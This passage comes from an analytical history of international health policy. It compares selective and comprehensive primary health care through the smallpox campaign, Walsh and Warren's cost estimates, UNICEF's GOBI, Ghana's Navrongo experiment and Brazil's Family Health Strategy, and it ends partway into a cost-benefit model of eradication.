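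Smallpox fits poorly with the eradicators' claim that precise goals attract money. According to Henderson, cash donations to WHO for the programme totalled $79,500 from 1967 to 1973. Some countries gave vaccine, and the United States paid for most of the work in western and central Africa, but a precise and popular goal did not bring in much cash until late in the campaign. The historical record better supports the eradicators' claim that vague goals attract even less. Cueto, who is sympathetic to Alma-Ata, finds that most international agencies preferred short technical programmes with clear budgets. Medcalf, Bhattacharya and colleagues add in *Health for All*, a 2015 collection of historical essays, that critics attacked the declaration as too costly and unrealistic within a year of the conference.

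None of this shows that the smallpox campaign harmed primary health care. Birn, one of the campaign's sharpest critics, concludes that Mahler overstated the danger. She gives far more weight to the economic crisis of the early 1980s and to the West's turn to conservative governments, which cut public spending on health and pressed poor countries to do the same.

The veterans also argued that special programmes made better use of limited money. They said that a few teams were easier to supervise and that vaccine cost much less per dose in large vials. Because the vaccine spoiled soon after a vial was opened, the saving depended on many people coming on the same day. Comparatively few people sought vaccination on their own, whereas a well-publicised mass campaign could usually reach more than 80 per cent. These arguments apply to vaccination and similar one-off measures, but not to a woman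 in labour or a child with pneumonia, who needs somebody nearby on whatever day it happens.

### Facts and aims

Part of the quarrel was over the meaning of "vertical". In his 1980 article Henderson defined a vertical programme as one with clear objectives, a system for monitoring progress and a management structure. Under this definition a well-run network of village clinics would be vertical. Gonzalez had defined the term by separate, single-purpose machinery, which the delegates at Alma-Ata wanted to merge into general services. Mahler could have accepted nearly all the management practices Henderson asked for without accepting separate machinery.

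The two sides also disagreed about measurable facts. Henderson believed that poor countries had many underused health workers, who performed well once they had direction and motivation. If he was right, smallpox teams could borrow them with little harm to patients. Birn argues that campaigns displaced spending on housing, nutrition, sanitation and health services. Neither Henderson nor Birn quantifies the claim.

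Better figures would not have settled everything, however, because the two sides wanted different things. Henderson judged a programme by how much disease it prevented. The delegates at Alma-Ata also wanted each community to help choose its own priorities, and they regarded a fairer distribution of care as an aim of health policy as well as a means to lower death rates.

Smallpox shows how eradication and community participation could conflict. In Brazil, South Africa and parts of eastern Africa, the usual form was variola minor, which caused mild illness and killed few people. Health officials there reasonably ranked it below many other problems, and a village asked to name its greatest need would probably have done the same. But the virus could spread to other countries, so a worldwide campaign had to persuade people to work on a disease they would not have chosen. Supporters of eradication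 could have cited Article IX of the declaration, in which the delegates agreed that better health in any one country benefits every other, though advocates of participation could have replied that the campaign asked the poorest countries to put the world's priorities before their own.

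## Selective primary health care and its critics

About a year after the Alma-Ata conference, Julia Walsh of Harvard Medical School and Kenneth Warren of the Rockefeller Foundation proposed a way for governments to save lives until primary health care reached everyone. The foundation, a private charity, had run disease campaigns since the 1910s. In *Selective Primary Health Care*, first published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1979, Walsh and Warren (1980) called the goal of the Declaration of Alma-Ata "above reproach", but they thought that poor countries had neither the money nor the trained staff to reach it by 2000. They recommended starting with the few diseases that killed the most people and already had cheap, effective remedies, an approach their subtitle called an "interim strategy".

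### How they chose the diseases

Walsh and Warren judged each infection by how common it was, how much illness it caused, how often it killed and how feasible it was to control. On these criteria they ranked malaria above Lassa fever and roundworm. Lassa fever had killed 30 to 66 per cent of patients in the few known outbreaks, but nobody knew how it spread and there was no vaccine. Roundworm infected a billion people but rarely killed them, and people who took the drugs soon caught it again. Malaria killed a much smaller share of its victims than Lassa fever and infected fewer people than roundworm, but it killed about a million children a year in Africa alone, and insecticide and preventive drugs worked against it.

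Walsh and Warren sorted about two dozen conditions into priority groups, without a formula or numerical weights. Diarrhoea, measles, malaria, whooping cough, schistosomiasis and tetanus in newborns received high priority. Polio was in the middle group because it killed relatively few people.

Respiratory infections show how much the ranking depended on the available remedies. Walsh and Warren estimated that these infections killed 4 to 5 million people a year, about twice as many as malaria and measles together, but ranked them in the middle because they knew of no effective way to control them. In Narangwal, a research project in Indian villages, penicillin injections had halved deaths among children with signs of pneumonia, but Walsh and Warren wanted more evidence before recommending the method. A major killer could therefore miss the short list because researchers had not yet tested a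 cheap treatment well enough. Walsh and Warren proposed spending more on research, which they considered inexpensive for the number of people it might help.

The short list consisted of measles and diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccines for children over six months, tetanus vaccine for pregnant women, encouragement of long-term breastfeeding, the drug chloroquine for feverish children under three in areas with malaria, and packets of oral rehydration salts. Parents mix the salts with water to replace the fluid a child loses through diarrhoea. Governments could add or remove items to suit local needs.

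### What a death averted would cost

Walsh and Warren took their costs from a study of Botswana's health services by Oscar Gish and a colleague. On a sample trip of 490 miles, a mobile health unit saw 753 patients. Transport cost $254.78, salaries $255.02, drugs $430.42 and equipment $11.04, for a total of $951.26, or $1.26 per contact.

They applied this figure to an imaginary rural district in sub-Saharan Africa with 500,000 inhabitants, 100,000 of them aged five or under. At the average rates they used, the district would have about 23,000 births a year, some 3,400 infant deaths and 9,500 deaths in all. A mobile unit would visit each place every four to six months. If it reached half of the young children and their mothers and half of the pregnant women, they expected deaths to fall by at least 50 per cent for measles, 30 per cent for whooping cough, 25 to 30 per cent for diarrhoea and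 25 per cent for malaria. They also expected less neonatal tetanus. They concluded that the programme would cost 25 cents per inhabitant per year, and $200 to $250 for each infant or child death averted.

Walsh and Warren did not publish their intermediate calculations, but the size of the programme can be worked out from their figures. At 25 cents a head, the district would spend $125,000 a year. That would pay for about 99,000 contacts, enough to see 33,000 to 50,000 people two or three times each. At $200 to $250 per death averted, it would prevent 500 to 625 deaths a year. Walsh and Warren estimated that young children accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of all deaths in most poor countries, which would be 3,800 to 5,700 deaths a year in this district. The package would prevent roughly 9 to 16 per cent of them.

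Some of the assumptions were optimistic. For a unit that reaches half the children to halve measles deaths, the vaccine has to protect practically every child who receives it, unless vaccination also slows the spread of measles among unvaccinated children. A child needs three doses of DTP vaccine, so must meet the unit three times. The Botswana bill also has no separate entry for training and supervising staff or for keeping vaccine cold.

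Walsh and Warren then compared the package with the alternatives:

| Programme | Cost per inhabitant | Cost per death averted | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective package, mobile units | $0.25 a year | $200–250 | Infants and children |
| Basic primary health care, village projects | $0.40–7.50 a year (median $2.00) | $144–20,000 (median $700) | Infants |
| Spraying houses against malaria | $2.00 a year | $600 | Infants |
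| Water supply and sanitation | $30–54 to build | $3,600–4,300 | Infants and children |

The malaria row understates the value of spraying because it counts only infant deaths, although spraying protected everyone in the house. Elsewhere in the paper, Walsh and Warren counted all ages and put the cost at $250 per death averted, about the same as for their own package. In the model district, spraying would have cost $1 million a year and averted some 3,800 deaths, assuming the 40 per cent fall in the death rate that they cited. That is at least six times as many deaths as the package would have averted, for eight times the money. They had good reason to hesitate over spraying, however, because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to DDT and the substitutes cost five to ten times as much. DDT made up about a third of the budget, so a switch would have raised the yearly cost from $2 to between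 $4.70 and $8 a head.

The comparison with basic primary health care, which meant village health workers and clinics but not water or sanitation, is also uneven. The $700 median came from real projects and included the cost of problems in the field, while the $200 to $250 for the selective package was a forecast. The projects had also offered different services over 15 to 20 years, often without a control group. At Narangwal, one of the few projects with careful cost data, medical care averted infant deaths for $144 each, less than the forecast for the selective package, but deaths among children aged one to three cost $988 each to avert. On this evidence, the selective package was probably cheaper than a typical village project, but Walsh and Warren could not show that it was cheaper than a good one.

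### The published objections

The first weakness, which Walsh and Warren acknowledged, was that nobody had yet attempted a programme that prevented and treated a chosen group of diseases in a defined population. The individual vaccines and drugs had worked in trials, but no direct evidence showed that one mobile service could deliver them all at $1.26 a contact.

They also acknowledged that they had counted only deaths. They left out illness and disability because these were harder to measure, and they mentioned other benefits they could not price, such as the time women save when water is close to home. Berman (1982), in *Selective primary health care: Is efficient sufficient?*, objected that planners were using a simple technical test to solve complicated public health problems. He argued that cost-effectiveness was not a sufficient basis for planning primary health care, because ranking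 programmes by one result undervalues any that produce several.

Briscoe (1984), in *Water Supply and Health in Developing Countries*, argued that Walsh and Warren had underestimated the benefits of water supply and overstated its cost. They had assumed that public taps would reduce diarrhoea by about 5 per cent, but a review of 24 studies found typical reductions of 30 to 40 per cent. They had also counted the full cost of construction and ignored what families already paid for water. New taps would have saved poor families money in Lima, where households that bought water from vendors used 23 litres per person a day and spent 105 soles a month, while those with a public tap used 78 litres and spent 22 soles.

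Walsh replied that in almost a third of the studies the effect was small or too slight to measure, and that food spread much of the diarrhoea in many places. But she accepted a typical reduction of 20 to 50 per cent, far above the original estimate of 5 per cent.

Briscoe's correction greatly lowers the estimated cost of preventing a death through water supplies, but they still rank below the selective package if only deaths are counted. If diarrhoea deaths fell six to eight times as much as Walsh and Warren had assumed, and if all the benefit came from diarrhoea, each death averted would cost about $450 to $720, still roughly two or three times the forecast for the selective package. The studies Briscoe used also compared places with and without good water, which may have differed in wealth too. His stronger argument was about who should weigh the benefits. In the lowlands of Lesotho, 30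 per cent of families spent more than 160 minutes a day fetching water. Surveys of poor women often found water near the top of their priorities, and a mother who spends hours carrying it has less time to breastfeed or to give a sick infant rehydration solution. Walsh suggested that public works or agriculture departments might be better placed than health planners to pay for water supplies, since they would benefit too. That was sensible, but it meant that a country could not use a health ministry's ranking alone to decide whether to build them.

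Other critics attacked the assumption that the package could be delivered. Gish, whose study had supplied the cost of the mobile unit, called the proposal "old wine in new bottles" and said that Walsh and Warren had ignored existing health services. Rifkin and Walt (1986), in *Why Health Improves*, summarise his reply and add their own evidence. They point out that a campaign might suppress measles for a year or two, but the disease returns unless a permanent service keeps reaching newborn children. In many countries, far fewer mothers used rehydration solution than had learned to make it. In one project in Bangladesh, 40 per cent of the rehydration packets went to people over 14 and only 3 per cent to children under one, the group most likely to die of dehydration.

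The Kasongo project in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) challenged Walsh and Warren's main number, which neither Briscoe nor Gish had done. The project vaccinated a high proportion of young children against measles, and measles deaths fell noticeably, but about as many children died overall as before, from other causes. Walsh and Warren's calculation assumes that a child saved from measles survives. If malnutrition and other infections kill many of the same children soon afterwards, the package averts fewer deaths and each death averted costs more. Kasongo was a single project and cannot show how common this was.

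Some objections did not depend on the numbers. Debabar Banerji, an Indian public health scholar, argued in 1984 that selective care denied communities a say in planning, left people with diseases ranked as low priority to suffer and reinforced authoritarian habits. Rifkin and Walt make a similar case. They write that supporters of Alma-Ata see better health as the result of a long process that people control themselves, whereas selective care is a programme controlled by professionals and expected to show results soon. They consider the two views irreconcilable. The aims do seem irreconcilable, but the practices less so, since a health worker who answers to a village committee can still vaccinate children. Rifkin and Walt themselves say that supporters of the longer process do not reject medical technology.

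Walsh defended the package as "an entry point" that governments could expand as they found more money and better remedies, rather than a "band-aid" or a complete answer. In *Selectivity within primary health care*, Walsh (1988) still argued that scarce resources forced governments to set priorities. But she moved closer to the critics by conceding that large selective programmes had lacked impact, probably because planners had neglected community and political involvement and the necessary management and finance. Gish had made a similar argument six years earlier.

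### UNICEF and GOBI

In 1979 the Rockefeller Foundation based a small conference at its centre in Bellagio, Italy, on Walsh and Warren's paper. The heads of the World Bank and the US Agency for International Development helped organise it, and Mahler attended after some hesitation. The most important convert was UNICEF under James Grant, an economist and lawyer who believed that agencies with limited money and brief political opportunities should turn general goals into specific actions with deadlines.

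UNICEF's version of the short list became known as GOBI, for growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation. Health workers would weigh children regularly and chart their weight to detect malnutrition early. Some agencies later added food supplements, female literacy and family planning, making it GOBI-FFF. UNICEF added growth monitoring to the measures Walsh and Warren had recommended and dropped their malaria drugs. It also left out treatment for respiratory infections. Cueto explains that this treatment was thought to require antibiotics, which health workers without medical degrees could not legally give in many of the affected countries. UNICEF said in 1985 that its four methods could halve child deaths and save up to 20,000 children a day.

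Donors preferred some of the four GOBI measures to others. Growth charts were hard to use, particularly for mothers who could not read, and they helped an underweight child only if someone followed up with food or treatment. Promoting breastfeeding led to a conflict with the makers of infant formula, who sold about $2 billion worth a year, half of it in poor countries. The World Bank, UNICEF and US agencies increasingly concentrated on vaccines and rehydration salts. Birn notes that UNICEF continued to support essential drugs, district health systems and limits on the marketing of formula, although GOBI-FFF dominated its work.

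Colombia had one of the most impressive results. In 1975 only 9 per cent of its infants had received DTP vaccine. In 1984 the government launched a national immunisation crusade, helped by hundreds of teachers, priests, police officers, journalists and Red Cross volunteers. Coverage reached 75 per cent in 1989 and 87 per cent in 1990. Infant mortality fell too, though Cueto does not estimate how much of this was due to vaccination. His figures skip from 1975 to 1989, so they also do not show how much coverage had risen before the crusade.

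Colombia's vaccination crusade is still strong evidence that a middle-income country could vaccinate nearly all its infants within a few years. It also weakens the charge that selective programmes ignored the public, since it depended on people outside the health service. But those people helped to carry out a decision that others had made, which was the kind of participation Rifkin and Walt had complained about. The national coverage figure does not show whether clinics improved in other ways.

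These successes did not reconcile WHO and UNICEF, whose relations became acrimonious in the early 1980s. Kenneth Newell, who had run WHO's division for strengthening health services, was the harshest critic. He called selective care "a threat" that "can be thought of as a counter-revolution". In *Selective primary health care*, Newell (1988) explained that after malaria eradication failed, some people at WHO had come to see health services as valuable in their own right, as well as a way of delivering treatments. He associated primary health care with power, ownership, equity and dignity. His objection did not depend on the cost per death averted, because he did not accept averting deaths as the main purpose of a health service.

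Newell's term "counter-revolution" is an unfair description of Walsh and Warren's intentions, since they endorsed the goal of Alma-Ata and disputed only how soon countries could reach it. It fits some of the consequences better. Cueto found that many Latin American health ministries set up a small, underfunded primary health care programme and concentrated on one or two of the GOBI measures. Banerji (1999), in *A Fundamental Shift in the Approach to International Health*, went much further than Newell, charging that rich countries had "invented" selective care to protect their commercial and political interests and that their retribution for Alma-Ata had been "sharp and swift".

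### Why the interim strategy lasted

Walsh and Warren wanted selective services to continue "until comprehensive primary health care can be made available to all". They set no date and did not say which services a government should add first or how to tell when the interim period was over. The interim period could therefore last as long as comprehensive care remained unaffordable.

In the 1980s comprehensive care became much harder to afford. *Disease in a Debt Crisis* (Kanazawa 2020) traces WHO's dealings with the World Bank in these years, partly through the Bank's archives. In December 1980 WHO's Executive Board still maintained that most countries could achieve health for all at no extra cost by redistributing their budgets. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not meet foreign debt repayments of $80 billion, and Chile and Peru soon had similar emergencies. By 1985 much of Africa faced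 both debt and famine. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lent money on condition that governments cut spending. Morocco's delegate told the World Health Assembly in 1986 that this usually meant cutting health budgets too, because governments did not always treat health as a priority.

WHO had weakened its own position. Its leaders acknowledged in 1986 that they had never properly costed health for all. That September, officials from WHO and the Bank agreed that governments might have to abandon the promise of free care. The Bank also published a report that year recommending patient fees. Fees could work badly. In Indonesia, hospitals at first exempted the poor but a few years later charged everyone, and local officials spent the income on public projects such as roads.

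At least for the World Bank, this history does not support Banerji's claim of swift retribution by the rich countries. The Bank's health staff saw themselves as mediators between WHO and the Rockefeller Foundation. The Bank's early health loans, including one to Tunisia in 1981 and one to Kenya in 1982, paid for broad primary care, and it turned to fees and insurance only around 1986. Kanazawa cites other historians who blame the United States under President Reagan, which preferred to work through the Bank because it thought poor countries had too much influence at the UN.

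Debt does not explain the origin of selective care, because Walsh and Warren published their paper, and the donors met at Bellagio, three years before Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its debts. Some governments had never been committed to comprehensive primary care. A study that Mahler commissioned in 1981 found that most countries had not reorganised their health plans around primary care, and that when they asked donors for health money they usually wanted hospitals or projects that would also help farming or education. Doctors in Latin America, most of whom worked in city hospitals, resisted a policy that gave authority to village workers. Austerity made these governments less likely to adopt comprehensive care, but they could still afford vaccines that cost a few cents per person.

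Donors also preferred programmes whose results they could measure. They could count vaccinated infants and distributed packets within a year, but a village's control over its own health was hard to measure. Unger and Killingsworth (1986), in *Selective primary health care*, listed measurable results among the attractions of selective care for donors, along with its appeal to private companies and the fact that it left existing institutions alone. WHO published targets for health for all, such as spending 5 per cent of national income on health and reducing infant deaths below 50 per 1,000 births. But most supporters of Alma-Ata avoided them because they thought national averages were unreliable and concealed inequality within countries. This was a reasonable worry, but avoiding the targets left donors with measured results only from selective programmes.

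Smallpox also had some influence. Walsh and Warren cited smallpox vaccination as proof that mobile units could work, and Cueto believes that the 1980 victory over smallpox helped to make immunisation popular with donors. But neither the paper nor the package aimed to eradicate anything, and Birn found no sign that the frequent UNICEF and WHO meetings of the 1980s explicitly discussed smallpox eradication. This fits her judgement that Mahler overstated the danger from the smallpox example and that the economic crisis mattered more. She acknowledges that an influence everyone took for granted might not appear in the minutes. Even so, the timing and the money support her judgement. Smallpox probably helped donors to choose vaccines from the short list, but debt and budget cuts better explain why so few governments went beyond it.

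## What comprehensive primary health care achieved where it was tried

The selective programmes of the 1980s gave donors results they could count within a year or two. Comprehensive primary health care had broader aims, so whether it succeeded depends partly on which of them one counts. At the least, success would mean that fewer people died than would have died without it, and that the poor gained as much as anyone. It would also mean that a country could run the service everywhere and keep paying for it. The delegates at Alma-Ata wanted more than clinics, so communities should also have helped to run the service, and other ministries should have acted on causes of illness such as dirty water.

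The effects of comprehensive primary health care are much harder to measure than the end of smallpox. A government that reforms its whole health service changes many things at once, and the benefits may take a decade to appear. Incomes, schooling and vaccines also change over that time, and a service for everyone leaves no untreated group for comparison.

Some well-known success stories have these problems. Acharya, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining primary health care*, credit China's barefoot doctors with reducing infant mortality from 200 to 34 per 1,000 births between 1962 and 1982. But China started the programme only in 1968, and 1962 came just after a catastrophic famine. They also link Ethiopia's village health workers to a fall in under-five mortality from 203 per 1,000 in 1990 to 58 in 2016, although the workers started in 2003. Both programmes may have saved many lives,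 but these figures cannot show how many.

Acharya and colleagues reviewed 134 documents on community-based care published since 1975 and concluded that it improved access to services. Narrative reviews, programme descriptions and policy commentaries made up 62 per cent of the documents. Only 16 per cent, about 21, were primary studies, and two of those were randomised trials. The team selected documents for relevance without screening them for quality, so the review is weak evidence of how large the benefits were.

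### The Navrongo experiment

Ghana ran one of the few large experiments, in Kassena-Nankana, a poor rural district in the north. Its name comes from the district's main town, Navrongo. Pence, Nyarko and colleagues, in *The Impact of the Navrongo Community Health and Family Planning Project*, describe how it worked. Researchers divided the district into four areas and randomly assigned a different way of organising care to each:

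- In one area, nurses moved from clinics into the villages. They lived in houses that the villagers had built, treated common illnesses there and visited every household in 90-day rounds.
- In another, village health committees appointed volunteers, most of them men, who received two weeks of training. They had malaria drugs and painkillers but no antibiotics or vaccines, and they referred serious cases to clinics.
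- A third area had both nurses and volunteers.
- The fourth kept its ordinary clinics.

All four areas had the same number of health workers per person and the same medical supplies, so the experiment tested how to use staff better rather than the effect of hiring more. Interviewers visited every household every 90 days to record births, deaths and moves among about 140,000 people, which produced more complete records than most poor rural districts had.

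The project became famous for the finding, reported by Binka, Bawah and colleagues (2007) in *Rapid achievement of the child survival millennium development goal*, that posting nurses to villages had cut child mortality by more than half in three years. The most intensive version cost less than $10 per person a year. This was far more than the 25 cents Walsh and Warren had forecast for their package in the 1970s, but it paid for a much fuller service.

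Some of the halving in under-five mortality reflects a decline that was also under way elsewhere in the district. *Implementation of the Community-based Health Planning and Services (CHPS)* (Elsey, Abboah-Offei and colleagues, 2023), a review of 58 studies, reports that by 2003 the rate had fallen from 224 to 100 per 1,000 in the area with both nurses and volunteers, and from 212 to 145 in the area with clinics alone. If the first area had improved only as fast as the second, its rate would have been about 153. The extra services were therefore associated with a large gain, a death rate about a third lower than expected.

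The results of other analyses of the same district are less consistent. *The effect of community nurses and health volunteers on child mortality* (Pence and colleagues, 2007) compared death rates before the project with those during its first five years, adjusting for differences between families. *Does the provision of community health services offset the effects of poverty* (Bawah, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) followed 94,599 children up to 2010. The last column below gives the 2019 paper's results for children whose mothers had no schooling and whose households were outside the richest fifth, who made up more than three-quarters of the total.

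| Original service in the area | Change in under-five mortality by April 2000 | Risk of death for disadvantaged children born 2008–2010, relative to the clinics-only area |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | −14% | 1.11 |
| Volunteers | +14% | 0.98 |
| Nurses and volunteers | +8% | 0.67 |
| Clinics only | −4% | 1.00 |

Only two of these results are statistically significant, the 14 per cent fall with nurses alone and the 0.67 for nurses and volunteers together, and they favour different services. The combined service had no measurable effect by 2000 but had the only lasting advantage ten years later, perhaps because it needed time to work well. The areas also became more alike after 2003, when the government added nurses or volunteers to those that had lacked them.

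The experiment cannot settle the matter because, although it covered tens of thousands of children, it tested each type of service in only one area. Anything else that happened in an area, such as a bad harvest or an unusually good supervisor, could be mistaken for an effect of the service there. Statistical tests that count children rather than areas make the results seem more certain than they are.

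Mortality also fell steeply in every area, including the one with clinics only. Children born in 2008–2010 had a 63 per cent lower risk of death than those born in 1990–1995. Bawah and colleagues attribute much of this general fall to vitamin A, insecticide-treated bed nets and other preventive and curative care that the Navrongo research centre introduced across the district, and think better living conditions may also have helped. Vitamin A and bed nets would also fit within selective primary health care, which concentrates on a short list of interventions.

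No analysis found that volunteers working alone reduced child deaths among the poor, which is awkward for supporters of Alma-Ata, who had relied on such briefly trained villagers. Pence's team found that deaths among one-year-olds more than doubled in the volunteers' area. They could not explain this and called for research into the causes of death and where parents had sought help. Parents may have gone first to a volunteer who could not treat pneumonia and so reached a clinic too late, but nobody has shown this.

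Volunteers did seem to help when they worked with nurses. Elsey and colleagues report that by 2001 fertility in the area with both was 15 per cent lower than in the clinics-only area, a difference that neither nurses nor volunteers achieved alone. Winning over chiefs and husbands probably mattered more for contraception than for treating a child with malaria.

### From one district to all of Ghana

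Ghana made the combined model national policy in 1999, but expansion was slow at first. According to a national analysis that Elsey and colleagues cite, only 9.9 per cent of births recorded in surveys from 2003 and 2008 were in communities within 8 kilometres of the new service. In 2018 the health service checked which local zones had the necessary staff, equipment and buildings, and struck off the rest. Only 22.4 per cent of zones in the North East region and 33.8 per cent in the Northern region were working effectively. In September 2019 the country had 5,155 functional zones, but fewer than half had a house for the nurse, which the Navrongo team had found essential.

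Lack of money was the most common explanation. Some politicians also had nurses' houses built around the time of local elections without providing staff or equipment. In the Volta region, a narrower scheme that trained community workers to treat only malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia delivered correct treatment more cost-effectively than the national model.

Further investment could still improve the results. *The Ghana essential health interventions program* (Awoonor-Williams, Bawah and colleagues, 2013) describes a project to strengthen the model, particularly its care of newborns, in the region where it began. After five years, newborn mortality in four project districts was about half that in seven comparison districts. This estimate is imprecise, as the data are consistent with a reduction of 2 to 72 per cent, and infant mortality did not differ significantly.

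### Brazil's Family Health Strategy

Brazil tried a broad approach on a much larger scale through what is now the Family Health Strategy, which its health ministry created in 1994. *Health capabilities and the determinants of infant mortality in Brazil, 2004–2015* describes teams of a doctor, a nurse, a nursing assistant and community health workers, each team responsible for everyone living in one area. Their services are free. The number of teams rose from 5,421 in 2001 to 42,784 in 2019, according to *Infant mortality and family health strategy in the 3rd health regional*, a study of part of the state of Paraná.

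Because the programme reached some municipalities earlier than others, researchers could compare changes in each place as coverage grew. This method removes the effect of anything constant in a municipality, such as a long history of poverty. Rasella, Aquino and Barreto (2010), in *Impact of the Family Health Program on the quality of vital information*, applied it to 5,507 municipalities from 2000 to 2006. They found that higher coverage was associated with lower rates of under-five deaths that occurred without medical attention or had no clearly recorded cause. Such deaths are a good indicator of whether a service reaches people who previously had none.

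*Infant mortality in Brazil, 1980-2000* summarises two studies that examined the Family Health teams along with a related programme of community health agents. Peixoto found a significant reduction in infant mortality in south-eastern municipalities between 1999 and 2003. Guanais and Macinko found similar benefits between 1998 and 2006 in municipalities with more than 10,000 people.

The method cannot remove the effects of other things that changed at the same time. In 2003 Brazil introduced Bolsa Família, a monthly payment to poor families who took their young children for check-ups and vaccinations. If payments and health teams expanded in the same poor places, it is hard to tell their effects apart. Most studies also used averages for whole municipalities. *Associations between primary healthcare and infant health outcomes*, a study of low-income mothers in Rio de Janeiro, points out that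 this limits what they can show about cause. They do not show that the infants who survived were the ones whose families the teams had visited.

Bastos, Menzies and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of the Brazilian family health on selected primary care*, wrote that there was still no consensus on how the strategy affected health. Agreement among the infant mortality studies makes some benefit likely, but its size is uncertain. Infant mortality has fallen more slowly since 2009, although the number of teams kept growing. *The Determinants of Infant Mortality in Brazil, 2010–2020* reports that infant mortality rose in 2016, ending a 25-year decline. That decline must have started before the first teams did, so the strategy can explain only part of it.

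### Comparisons between countries

Rohde, Cousens and colleagues (2008), in *30 years after Alma-Ata*, identified the 30 low- and middle-income countries where under-five mortality had fallen fastest and examined their health services. All 30 had expanded selective measures such as immunisation and family planning. Fourteen had gone on to build comprehensive primary health care, which the researchers judged mainly by whether most women gave birth with a skilled attendant. Thailand had the fastest fall, 8.5 per cent a year, enough to halve child mortality in about eight years. It had achieved universal immunisation and skilled care at birth, with little inequality.

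Both sides can use these results. Sixteen of the 30 countries reduced child deaths very quickly without comprehensive care, so it was not necessary for rapid progress. The other 14 went on to build comprehensive care, which shows that selective services could be a first step toward it, as Walsh and Warren had hoped.

The comparison cannot show that comprehensive care caused the faster decline. Rohde and colleagues selected countries because child mortality had fallen quickly, so a country that built comprehensive services but made slow progress would not be among the 30. Estimating the effect would also require knowing how many such countries there were.

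### Schemes that failed

The programmes that failed were often larger than those that succeeded. Bhatia and Rifkin report in *A renewed focus on primary health care* (2010) that India's national community health worker scheme, one of the first after Alma-Ata, disappeared within ten years, and that many of the good programmes were small projects run by charismatic leaders. Pence and colleagues cite a 1987 review that found small, well-managed schemes could improve health, but found little conclusive evidence that national ones did.

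Paying health workers was a recurring problem. Before the Navrongo experiment, Ghana tried using volunteers who were supposed to earn an income by selling medicines. An internal evaluation in 1992 found this unreliable, and officials concluded that community workers needed regular salaries and formal training. In China, the barefoot doctors came to depend on fees when the government abandoned its socialist policies, and many poor people went without care. *Alma-Ata 30 years on* (Lawn, Rohde and colleagues, 2008) adds that the lending conditions of the 1980s often limited how many nurses and doctors a government could hire, so even a committed health ministry could not always staff its clinics.

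Supporters of Alma-Ata could fairly blame a lack of funding for many of these cases. But the declaration had promised care at a cost each country could afford, without a budget showing what that cost would be. Forty years later, governments met again in Kazakhstan and adopted a new declaration on primary health care. Walraven (2019), in *The 2018 Astana Declaration on Primary Health Care, is it useful?*, found that the new declaration, like the 1978 one, lacked specific actions.

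Narrow programmes could also go wrong in the villages. *Integrated primary health care in low- and middle-income countries* (Druetz, 2018) describes a malaria programme in Burkina Faso that trained village workers to hand out treatment. Many of these workers could not read their instructions, and some small children received adult doses because the packets looked alike. More than 80 non-governmental organisations were working on malaria in one district, and many village workers could no longer remember which of them had recruited them. The programme still needed supervision and coordination, even though its workers had only a short list of tasks.

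### Did the successes depend on unusual conditions?

Sceptics can argue that the successful countries would have done well anyway because they had committed governments or had invested in schools long before. Some of the support for this comes from *Good Health at Low Cost*, a 1985 Rockefeller Foundation report that Walsh and Warren helped to edit. It covered China, Costa Rica, Sri Lanka and the Indian state of Kerala, where people lived unusually long for their incomes, and its contributors gave much of the credit to political commitment and the education of women. Rohde and colleagues likewise found good governance and progress outside the health sector in almost all of the 14 countries with comprehensive care.

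One reply is that the successes had little in common politically. Walraven's list of countries with strong evidence of better health and less inequality at lower cost includes Chile, Cuba, Ethiopia, Nepal, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. Rohde and colleagues also note that their 30 countries include some with very low incomes, political instability or high rates of HIV. This is weaker support than it seems, because it describes all 30 countries, including the 16 that had only selective services.

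Navrongo provides better evidence on the effect of mothers' schooling. In the area that began with clinics only, children whose mothers had no schooling had a 35 per cent higher risk of dying than other children of similar wealth. Bawah and colleagues found no significant difference in the area with nurses and volunteers. Good local services could apparently protect young children from much of the effect of their mothers' lack of schooling. But Navrongo also had the advantage of a research centre that tested new methods and tracked every birth and death. Progress was slower elsewhere in Ghana, which suggests that such capable management was harder to copy than the nurses' role.

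### How much of Alma-Ata these cases carried out

The successful programmes mostly delivered the medical part of the Alma-Ata declaration. Lawn and colleagues reviewed thirty years of experience and judged community participation and action across sectors to be the weakest parts of primary health care, while essential drugs had done better.

Bhatia and Rifkin divide participation into mobilisation, in which people help with activities that professionals have chosen, and empowerment, in which people make decisions themselves. They cite a review that found measurable gains in child survival from home visits, group meetings and local health workers, which are mainly forms of mobilisation. The Navrongo villagers went somewhat further by advising on the design, building the nurses' houses and, in two of the areas, running committees that oversaw the volunteers. But researchers and officials had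 set the goals of lower mortality and fertility, and the experiment did not test whether villagers would have chosen different goals.

Action outside the health service was even rarer in the programmes with the best evidence. The Navrongo experiment did not include it. Brazil's payments to poor families came from a different ministry, and researchers usually treat them as a complication when estimating the health teams' effect. Cuba and Thailand came closer to carrying out all of Alma-Ata's programme. After its revolution, Cuba made care free, involved communities in health planning, and worked on education and sanitation while also running campaigns against particular diseases. Thailand combined primary care with other development programmes through an alliance of government and voluntary organisations. Neither country had a comparison group, so the evidence for the programme's effects is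 weakest where it was carried out most fully.

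## Whether a campaign with an end pays for itself

Clinics and disease-control programmes cost money every year for as long as they run. Supporters of eradication argue that it is the only kind of health programme that brings a permanent saving for a limited cost, because once the disease is gone, governments can stop vaccinating against it and treating patients.

### The arithmetic

Savings that arrive later are worth less than savings now, because money can earn interest in the meantime. At 5 per cent interest, $1 grows to $1.63 in ten years, so a saving of $1.63 ten years from now is worth $1 today. A saving of b dollars every year for ever is worth b/r today, where r is the interest rate, since a deposit of b/r would pay b in interest each year. If the campaign takes T years, the savings start T years late and are worth b/(r(1 + r)^T). They arrive only if the campaign succeeds, which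 has a probability p. The attempt therefore pays if

p × b / (r(1 + r)^T) > C

Here b is the yearly burden, meaning what the world spends and loses each year because the disease exists. C is the campaign's extra cost over ordinary control, valued at the start.

Suppose the disease burden is $1 billion a year, the campaign costs an extra $0.3 billion and takes ten years, and the interest rate is 5 per cent. Saving $1 billion a year for ever is worth $20 billion, or $12.3 billion if the saving starts ten years late. The campaign is worth its cost if its chance of success is better than 0.3/12.3, or just under 2.5 per cent, so a government could be right to try even if it expected to fail.

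The answer changes quickly when a campaign is slow or expensive. With the same burden and interest rate, the chance of success must be at least:

| Extra cost of the campaign | Done in 10 years | Done in 20 years | Done in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
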